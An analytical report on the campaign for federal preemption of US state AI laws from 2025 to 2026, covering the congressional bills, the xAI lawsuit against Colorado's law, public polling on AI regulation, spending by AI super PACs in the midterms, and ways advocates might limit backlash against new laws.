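The campaign for federal preemption is a reaction to state AI legislation, but mostly not to the frontier safety laws that AI safety advocates worked for. American companies that dislike a state's AI law can ask Congress to override it, whereas European companies that dislike the AI Act have no higher legislature to turn to. Since May 2025, the industry's allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state laws this way. As of early December 2026, no preemption law had passed.

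### Why one state's law matters everywhere

An AI developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California regulates how the company trains or tests it, customers in every other state get that model too. One state's law can therefore raise a company's costs nationally, whereas a restaurant chain can follow different smoking rules in different cities.

Even rich opponents have almost no chance of blocking such laws everywhere if they fight them one state at a time. Hypothetically, if each of the fifty states independently had a 10 percent chance of passing a strict AI law this year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. If lobbying halved the chance in every state, the chance of a strict law somewhere would still be 92 percent. One vote in Congress could remove the risk in all fifty states, so it is worth seeking even if it is much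 harder to win than a vote in any single state. The tobacco industry and the NRA reasoned similarly when they asked states to override city laws.

Opponents also need allies in the higher level of government, and from January 2025 they had a sympathetic president and Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress. But state laws are harder to override than city laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Supporters of preemption therefore looked for other bills to attach it to.

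### Three attempts in 2025

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI for ten years. The Senate can pass budget bills by a simple majority, but its Byrd rule limits them to measures that affect the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the clause to get around this rule, so that states would have to comply with the moratorium to get money from a federal broadband program.

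Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She then decided that the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the clause. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Fewer than 99 senators opposed the moratorium itself, since even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

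That fall, Republican leaders considered putting preemption in the annual defense bill. Members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both parties that they strongly opposed any "sweeping moratorium" on state AI laws (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Congress left preemption out of the bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 rests on the premise that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation more than a light national standard would, particularly for startups (Baker Botts, *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force, which it did in January, to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, but Commerce had still not published the list by late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in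 Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The order also called for a draft federal law that would leave states' child safety rules alone, presumably because those rules had helped defeat the moratorium.

### How the federal bills changed in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that asked Congress to set one federal approach and limit what states could do, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*. The first detailed proposal came on June 4 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. In return, for three years no state could have enforced a law "specifically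 regulating the development" of an AI model, though laws about how people use or deploy AI would have remained enforceable.

People disagreed about how many laws that phrase covered. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The office also said that a California law requiring summaries of training data would be preempted, as would part of another on watermarks.

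Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to go further. The draft defined development broadly, to include choosing what to train a model for, fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe to release. When Congress has overridden state laws in other fields, courts have often given more weight to a law's effect than to its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already covered. A state chatbot law might fail in the same way if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

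Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. By December, Trahan had revised it again.

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's December version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any specifically regulating AI development, for three years | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models | None that is stronger than the federal rules |
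| Republican sponsors | Three | Three | None |

The Foundation for American Innovation, which likes the July bill, says the bill generally preserved states' authority over how people deploy and use AI. The bill's sponsors still presented it as a replacement for state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard".

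Preemption came up again in September, when senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Preemption then largely disappeared from the serious frontier AI bills in Congress. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the federal rules would be a minimum. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

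Trahan was under pressure from her own party throughout. House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of her and Obernolte releasing it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers from January. She therefore probably needs a Republican partner less than she did. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, though he isn't formally on the new version. Preemption could return, because Trump can veto any of these bills and might demand it in exchange for his signature.

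### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The administration has had more effect in Colorado, though less than it may appear. Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about hiring, mortgages or college admission did not discriminate. The legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 30, 2026, Government Technology reported.

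xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9, 2026. It made six constitutional claims, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, including that the law violated free speech by pushing developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect racial and other groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the administration's first lawsuit against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

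Within days, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado suspended enforcement at the request of all three parties, including the state. The state may not penalize anything a company does until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its rules. The order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in that session.

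The legislature replaced the Colorado AI Act with SB 26-189, which passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, the legal news site LawFuel reported. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. It instead requires companies to document the automated tools that materially influence important decisions and to tell consumers about them, and it gives consumers some rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

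Most of the weakening of Colorado's law probably came from ordinary bargaining inside the state. ArcaMax, a news syndicator, reported that a task force of technology companies, business groups, labor unions and progressive organizations worked out the new terms, and that Polis had convened it late in 2025, months before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have made the legislature act faster.

The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the case delays it, and companies are already contesting the rules for implementing it. In October the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the state's draft rules went beyond the text of the law and differed needlessly from other federal and state frameworks. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on the Chamber's behalf for at least twelve months to comply.

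### Is one national standard a good idea?

Many people who want preemption also want less regulation, but there is a decent case for a single standard even for someone who wants more. One argument is that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. This argument is weaker for the frontier laws, because the transparency rules in New York and Illinois are, according to Bullock, substantially identical to California's. Even where rules differ, they only conflict if one state forbids what another requires. If one state required an incident report within fifteen days and another within three, a company could comply with both by reporting within three.

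Small firms make a better case for preemption, but it applies to laws other than SB 53. SB 53 exempts small developers from most of its duties, so a startup gains little from its removal. A small business that uses AI to screen job applicants in six states, however, might have to learn six laws about hiring software. The June draft explicitly exempted laws about the use of AI, the ones such a business would most like to simplify.

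Supporters also argue that California shouldn't make rules for a national market. This argument has some force as a matter of fairness, since people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators, but it is less promising as constitutional law. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, although most of the farmers who had to change their practices lived in other states. A state law that affects other states is usually valid unless Congress has acted, which helps explain why opponents of state AI laws want Congress to act.

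The strongest argument for federal regulation is that a federal agency could do the job more competently than the states. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, but the developers choose and pay the auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete over who can cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards. Bullock also argues that xAI can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

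The usual reply, that Washington offered nothing in exchange, was true of the moratorium, which Bullock said would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". The June draft did offer federal rules, and he considered them the best yet proposed. He still thought the draft would do more harm than good, because its freeze would also stop states from passing stronger laws from 2027 to 2029, as models became more dangerous. States have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a modest federal law might remain the only one for years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor of state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

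So the objection works well against a moratorium and fairly well against the June draft. It works less well against a law that replaces specific state rules with equivalent or stronger federal ones. Bullock says he would accept such a law as a very reasonable compromise.

### Who organized against preemption

Forty attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest groups opposed the 2025 moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it. Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, and California's Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, both attacked later attempts at preemption. Colorado's Democratic leaders were divided, with Governor Polis publicly supporting the moratorium and Attorney General Phil Weiser opposing it.

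Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected to the June 2026 draft. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Carson's group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption.

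Many of these people would not normally work together. A parent who wants limits on chatbots for children may never have heard of a frontier model. A Tennessee musician may care only about a state law against imitating her voice, and a conservative governor may dislike AI regulation but dislike orders from Washington more. A broad moratorium threatens all of them, which gives them a reason to sign the same letter. If Congress had tried to override only the state laws on frontier models in 2025, the AI safety groups might have had to oppose it alone.

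Each attempt also gave new people a reason to object. The moratorium was tied to broadband money, so a state with little interest in AI could lose funds for rural internet connections. The executive order exposed states to federal lawsuits. The June draft worried Massachusetts legislators who were working on data privacy and dealing with a boom in data centers. Mettler and colleagues' point about loss aversion in health insurance applies here too, because by 2025 many states had AI laws that some people already valued.

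Preemption is therefore a threat that provokes its own countermobilization. State officials and advocacy groups oppose it, as the industry opposed SB 1047. The theory's other conditions were also present. The House vote in May 2025 showed that preemption might succeed, and its opponents had allies in both parties.

It is hard to show that the coalition grew in size each time. Hundreds of legislators had signed letters in 2025, so the 203 signatures in June 2026 were not an increase. The range of groups opposing the June draft is better evidence. They included AI safety groups that liked much of what the draft offered, as well as unions and consumer advocates with quite different concerns.

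Narrowing the clause seems to have weakened the opposition. Capitol Releases published endorsements of the July bill from groups including Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, and the Alliance for a Better Future. Wiener had similarly divided the opponents of SB 1047 by asking for less the second time.

### Which state laws provoked the campaign?

The timing fits a reaction to state lawmaking in general. Colorado passed its law in May 2024, and by the time the House voted for a moratorium a year later, state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills. Most dealt with discrimination, deepfakes, chatbots, children or the government's own use of AI. No state had a frontier safety law yet, so the moratorium can't have been a response to an existing one. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 eight months before the vote and did not sign SB 53 until four months after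 it. SB 1047 had alarmed investors, though, and may have made some of them keener on federal action.

Preemption is by definition aimed at state laws, but the first ones attacked in court were not about catastrophic risk. Simpson recounts in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI sued California in late 2025 over its law on training data. xAI then sued Colorado over its law on AI discrimination, and the Justice Department chose that case for its first intervention.

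The administration's stated reasons support the same conclusion. The executive order stressed costs to startups, but the frontier laws mostly exempt startups. In the Colorado case, a Justice Department official complained of "woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that an administration proposal against state AI laws in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had repealed them two months before. By then the administration was evidently citing the law more as an example than because it threatened businesses.

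State AI laws, or the prospect of them, motivated the campaign, and without them there would have been nothing to preempt. Other factors also contributed. The administration opposed diversity programs and favored deregulation well outside AI, and it worried about losing a technological race with China. Republican control of Washington after the 2024 elections explains why the first serious attempt came in 2025 and not in 2024. If no legislator had ever proposed a frontier safety law, the industry would very likely have sought preemption anyway because of the other thousand bills.

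The link to frontier safety is closer in 2026. The July bill overrode state rules on the same subjects that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law covered. But its sponsors were hardly trying to abolish those rules, since Bullock found that the June draft the bill came from copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. A company that wants one federal version of a state law has accepted much more regulation than a company that wants no law, even if it also hopes to stop the next state from going further.

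States have kept passing AI laws despite the threat of preemption. Illinois added audits that California doesn't require. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. Laws like Connecticut's give companies new reasons to ask Congress for a single standard, whatever AI safety advocates do.

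## Have American voters turned against AI regulation?

American voters had not turned against AI regulation by late 2026. In each of the main polls that repeat a question, the share wanting more regulation held steady or rose, while investors and AI executives were paying for a large election campaign against it. That campaign did badly in the November 2026 midterms, but the results are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI laws than many commentators suggested.

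### Polls that repeat the same question

The longest series comes from the polling company YouGov, which asked Americans whether each of dozens of industries should have more regulation, less, or no change. It asked this in *Regulation of Industries* (2023), *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and *Industry Regulation* (2026).

Three other pollsters have each asked their own question twice. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in its topline report on AI (2026), asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks whether people want more regulation or less in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

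| Pollster | Date | People asked | More, or too little now | No change, or enough now | Less, or too much now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | February 2023 | 2,000 | 58% | 16% | 10% |
| YouGov | September 2024 | About 1,130 | 72% | 8% | 5% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | 683 | 79% | 8% | 5% |
| Quinnipiac University | April 2025 | – | 69% | 15% | – |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | – | 74% | 13% | – |
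| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 1,330 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 68% | 22% | 8% |
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | – | 60% | – | – |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | – | 66% | – | 12% |

(Dashes mark answers that the pollster did not offer and figures missing from its summary.)

Only rows from the same pollster are comparable. In early June 2026, The Center Square, a news service, found that 45 percent of registered voters thought there was too little regulation of AI. Annenberg began its survey a few weeks later and found 68 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from people without an opinion, since about a fifth of The Center Square's respondents chose none of the three answers, compared with 1 percent of Annenberg's. YouGov's *AI* (2026) found 75 percent in favor of more regulation two weeks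 after YouGov's other survey had found 79 percent, but the questions were worded differently, so this doesn't show a decline.

YouGov's 21-point rise in the share of people wanting more AI regulation is too large to be sampling error. It also doesn't reflect a general rise in support for regulation, since the share wanting more regulation of eleven other industries, from advertising to dairy, rose by less than one point on average between the 2023 and 2026 surveys. The share of people who were unsure about AI regulation fell by eight points, the share wanting no change fell by eight, and the share wanting less fell by five.

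The level of support for AI regulation is less impressive than the change in it, because many respondents seem to favor regulating nearly anything a pollster mentions. In 2023, YouGov asked about 44 industries, and in every one, more people wanted more regulation than wanted less.

Most Republicans also want more regulation of AI, though the gap with Democrats depends on the question. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 77 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats wanted more. The gap was wider in Annenberg's summer survey, where 58 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats said the government had done too little.

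### Does the thermostatic model explain the rise?

In the thermostatic model, public demand for more regulation falls when policy tightens and rises when it loosens. American AI policy has recently done both, because the federal government has favored lighter rules since January 2025 while several states have passed new ones.

The prediction therefore depends on which government people notice. Demand for regulation should have risen since the start of 2025 if they mostly follow Washington, but fallen, at least in the states that passed laws, if they mostly follow the states. Many people could guess which way federal policy was moving without following AI. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 48 percent said Trump wanted to decrease government regulation and 24 percent said he wanted to increase it.

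Demand rose seven points between September 2024 and March 2026, as the model predicts for people who follow Washington. But it had risen twice as much between February 2023 and September 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. If the public had been responding mainly to federal policy or to the president's party, demand should have fallen in those years.

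Demand for AI regulation has also risen faster since 2024 than in the usual thermostatic response. It grew by more than four points a year, about ten times the average movement that Coggins and colleagues found in opinion on regulating business.

A better explanation is that the public's preferred level of regulation rose as AI became more capable and familiar. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities grew from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives grew from 44 to 55 percent. People who have become more worried may want stricter rules even if their state has just passed some. The state laws could still have reduced demand for further regulation, a thermostatic response, but a larger increase in demand could have hidden the effect.

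National polls are a poor way to detect a backlash, because most Americans live in states without a frontier safety law. Comparing states, as the marriage studies did, would be better, but YouGov's regional figures are far too crude for that. In March 2026, 80 percent of Westerners wanted more regulation of AI, about the same as the national figure, but the survey included only 155 people in the West, and about half of the region's population lives outside California.

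Confidence in regulators has followed party lines more closely. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2026. The share rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. These changes probably have more to do with who is president than with AI, but they may matter later because some Democrats who want strict rules might not trust this administration to enforce them.

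### What would show how much regulation people want?

None of these series measures how much regulation people want in total, since someone who wants light regulation and someone who wants to ban large models may both ask for more. Verasight, a survey company, came closer by asking how much regulation AI should have. Of 2,840 respondents, 57 percent chose significant regulation, 34 percent some and 9 percent minimal.

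Asking this question again after a major law passes would help distinguish a thermostatic response from opinion backlash. But "significant" is vague, so some people's idea of it might change along with the law.

Questions about specific policies avoid that problem. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of adults would require companies to disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Eighty percent would let the federal government block a risky system, which goes further than anything in California's SB 53.

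Support this high is easier to get when a question doesn't mention tradeoffs. But Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans favored keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed Americans about particular AI proposals in 2024 and 2025. Repeating those questions, and asking people in California or New York whether they would keep, strengthen or repeal their state's law, would do more than any current polling series to separate how much regulation people want from whether they want more or less than they have now.

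Opinion on preemption is less settled. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) surveyed 14,928 adults in November 2025 and found about a third in support and a third opposed. In the company's smaller survey the following April, 40 percent opposed blocking state AI laws, 31 percent supported it, and 30 percent were unsure. Yet Annenberg found in early 2026 that 52 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, and only 15 percent preferred the states. Both sides of the preemption fight can therefore cite a poll, but the YouGov and Annenberg results are compatible, because a person can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to block state laws.

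### How much did the AI super PACs spend?

A few months after Andreessen Horowitz helped launch the super PAC network Leading the Future, another network, Public First, formed to oppose it and support stronger safeguards. Each has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

Public First has significant support from Anthropic, so the contest was partly between two groups of AI companies and their backers. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network $1 million.

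News reports gave very different totals for AI money in the midterms because they counted different things. The figures below come from Sledge, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), and Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $100 million | Money behind Leading the Future at its launch in August 2025 |
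| $107 million | Money raised by AI-focused PACs on both sides by mid-August 2026 |
| $55.5 million | Those PACs' spending on federal races by mid-August 2026 |
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on congressional primaries |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending in the general election |

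The $100 million at launch included pledges, though Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each. The $79 million includes Public First's money as well as the industry's spending against regulation, and it leaves out state races, which both sides were trying to influence.

### The Bores race and South Carolina

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of the state's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures. By either count, this was more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on primaries.

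Bores came second, which Leading the Future can fairly count as a victory. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation. Bores also had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. His loss is therefore poor evidence that attack ads defeated him or that voters objected to the RAISE Act.

The race may have affected other politicians more than it affected voters. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI safety bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars in advertisements against her and even more money in her favor.

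The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, which Trump won easily in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Leading the Future put most of its other general election money into safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending in South Carolina was more than 5 percent of the $79 million total, so either much of it came in the last days of the campaign or the race ratings Sledge used didn't count the state as contested.

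Critics of the industry see the spending on safe seats as a retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". A less embarrassing explanation is that the donors may want good relations with the next Congress, which gives them reason to support people who are certain to be in it. The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, which Leading the Future copied, gave money to friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties as well as punishing its enemies. But that would not explain why spending fell so sharply after the primaries, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

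A win-loss record, such as Public First's reported 10 wins among 17 candidates, doesn't show what a super PAC's money achieved, because any super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar races with and without the money, which is hard because the networks chose their races deliberately.

### Why data center votes are weak evidence

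Stan reports that on the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) counts at least 38 jurisdictions that approved bans or restrictions. The difference could come from counting measures instead of places, or from counting before all the results were in.

These lopsided votes matter to companies that need sites for data centers, but they are weak evidence of how voters view frontier safety laws. A data center can bring its neighbors noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills. Requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities would not reduce any of those problems. Someone could vote against a data center and have no opinion on AI safety, or could want strict safety rules and welcome a data center's tax payments.

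The Annenberg surveys show that opposition to data centers can grow without a similar change in attitudes toward AI regulation. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. Over the same period, the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, and the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42 to 39.5 percent. Both changes were within the margin of error. More than 90 percent of the respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the difference. Even heavy users of AI opposed local data centers, by 60 percent to 17 percent.

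A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have already organized against a project, so 40 defeats out of 41 don't mean that nearly every American community would vote the same way.

People who live near data centers, like those who live near Ontario's wind turbines, bear a visible burden and blame politicians for it. But in Ontario that anger hurt the sponsors of a climate policy, while American politicians have lately gained votes by promising to keep data centers out. Anger about data centers therefore helps supporters of some kinds of AI regulation, at least for now.

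### Why did Republicans lose in November?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and many accounts named AI as one reason. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The simplest explanation is that voters punished the president's party, as they usually do in midterms. The fate of the super PACs' own candidates supports this. In the closest races, Stan reports, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. If AI policy had decided those races, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. (They might not have, if few voters knew which candidate had taken which side's money.)

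Newton writes that exit polls showed voters were fed up with high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption in the Trump administration. But Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks anger about AI and the technology industry was also a powerful theme.

Surveys from before the election suggest that AI mattered to voters but ranked well below their top concerns. When Navigator asked people in October to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21 percent included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025, and about the same as for crime or taxes. But 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent chose jobs and the economy, and 41 percent chose health care. In May 2026, Fox News found that 77 percent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Far more people call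 a problem urgent when a pollster asks about it alone than choose it over other issues.

Democrats also had no clear advantage on AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. On AI, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with it. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, also found that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines. Because the parties were nearly tied on AI, the issue is unlikely to have produced a national swing, though unhappiness with Trump's approach may have added to it.

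Data centers may have affected the results in particular states. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new ones. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Both winners also benefited from running in a very good year for Democrats. Comparing precincts, as Stokes did in Ontario, could show how much data centers contributed.

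These explanations are also hard to separate completely. A voter who told an exit pollster she was angry about prices may have been thinking of her electricity bill and the data center down the road. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 14 percent expected a positive one. A voter who mentioned jobs may have been worried about automation. The share of people naming AI as their main issue therefore probably understates AI's influence somewhat.

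The winners' speeches suggest which AI issues Democrats thought were popular. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects only passages about technology, so it can't show how often candidates raised the subject. Most of the passages attack data centers, Elon Musk or large technology companies. A few are closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia mentioned AI safety, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia referred to warnings of human extinction, and Governor JB Pritzker boasted that Illinois had enacted the country's toughest AI regulations. Winning politicians evidently saw no need to hide AI regulation from voters.

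The industry's defenders can argue with some justification that the election was not a referendum on its agenda. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, as Smith notes, and the best-known sponsor of an AI safety law lost his race. But if the election wasn't a referendum on AI, Leading the Future can't easily claim that its winning candidates have a mandate to weaken regulation. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which suggests that investors still expected the result to matter.

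### Opposition and opinion moved apart

The share of Americans wanting more AI regulation grew between 2024 and 2026, while organized opposition expanded from letters and lobbying against one California bill to a national election campaign. This resembles the Iowa campaign that Bishin and colleagues studied. But that campaign could mobilize conservatives who already opposed same-sex marriage, while the AI industry's super PACs had no large group of voters who already disliked AI safety laws. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, only 7 percent of Republicans wanted less AI regulation.

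The lack of public support hasn't ended the campaign. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, and its main donors can afford to replace what it spent. A patient, well-funded lobby can influence bills in committee even when most voters disagree with it, particularly on an issue that four-fifths of voters don't rank among their top five concerns.

Newton offers social media as a warning. For about four years from 2018, members of both parties in Congress were publicly angry at social media companies and demanded action. Congress passed no comprehensive privacy law or new antitrust legislation, and nobody enforced the TikTok ban it eventually passed. Newton blames this partly on the lack of an agreed goal, because "regulating social media" meant something different to nearly every supporter. The same could happen with AI. The 79 percent who want more regulation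 include people worried about their jobs, their children, their electricity bills and the end of the world, and a bill that satisfies one group may do nothing for the others.

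## Can advocates reduce the backlash that a victory provokes?

Advocates can probably reduce the backlash to a law by changing its design, but this usually means giving up some of the law's benefits, and the most determined opponents may fight it anyway. In his 2019 article, Patashnik lists eight strategies. Some, such as relying more on taxes that few people notice, suit social programs better than AI rules. Others apply directly to AI rules, including assessing the potential for backlash while designing a policy, dividing the interests of opposing groups, and recognizing that a policy can unintentionally threaten people's status or identity. He thinks these strategies can "load the dice" in a reform's favor, but not that they can completely neutralize its opponents.

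A law can also pass easily and lose support later. *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2014) describes how policies can undermine their own support. Organized groups may discover losses they didn't foresee, politicians may exploit voters' dislike of losing what they have, and new alternatives may make the existing policy look worse. Advocates therefore can't judge the risk of backlash only by counting a bill's opponents on the day of the vote.

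### Making the law cost its opponents less

The simplest strategy is to ask for less, which gives opponents less reason to fund a campaign. California's SB 53 is the best AI example. Its narrower design won over companies that had resisted SB 1047, but Andreessen Horowitz remained hostile to state regulation. Narrowing a law mostly helps with opponents who object to its requirements rather than to states regulating AI at all.

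Advocates can also exempt or compensate the people a law would hurt most. In Milan, car owners who received help from the city did not move toward the party that opposed the ban. Few voters would want to pay some of the world's richest companies to obey a safety law, but governments can offer things other than money. For example, AI companies value a single federal standard, so preempting state laws in exchange for safety rules is a form of compensation.

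Exemptions cost the government less, but they reduce opposition only if the people they cover trust them. For example, many of the startups that fought SB 1047 would probably have paid nothing under it.

Phasing in a law's duties gives companies time to adapt and makes the costs seem distant. Governments often pass increases in the retirement age years before they take effect, which spares the people closest to retirement, who would object most. The Affordable Care Act introduced some protections for people with existing illnesses almost immediately and delayed the charge for going without insurance. In 2017, Congress reduced that charge to zero but left the protections in place.

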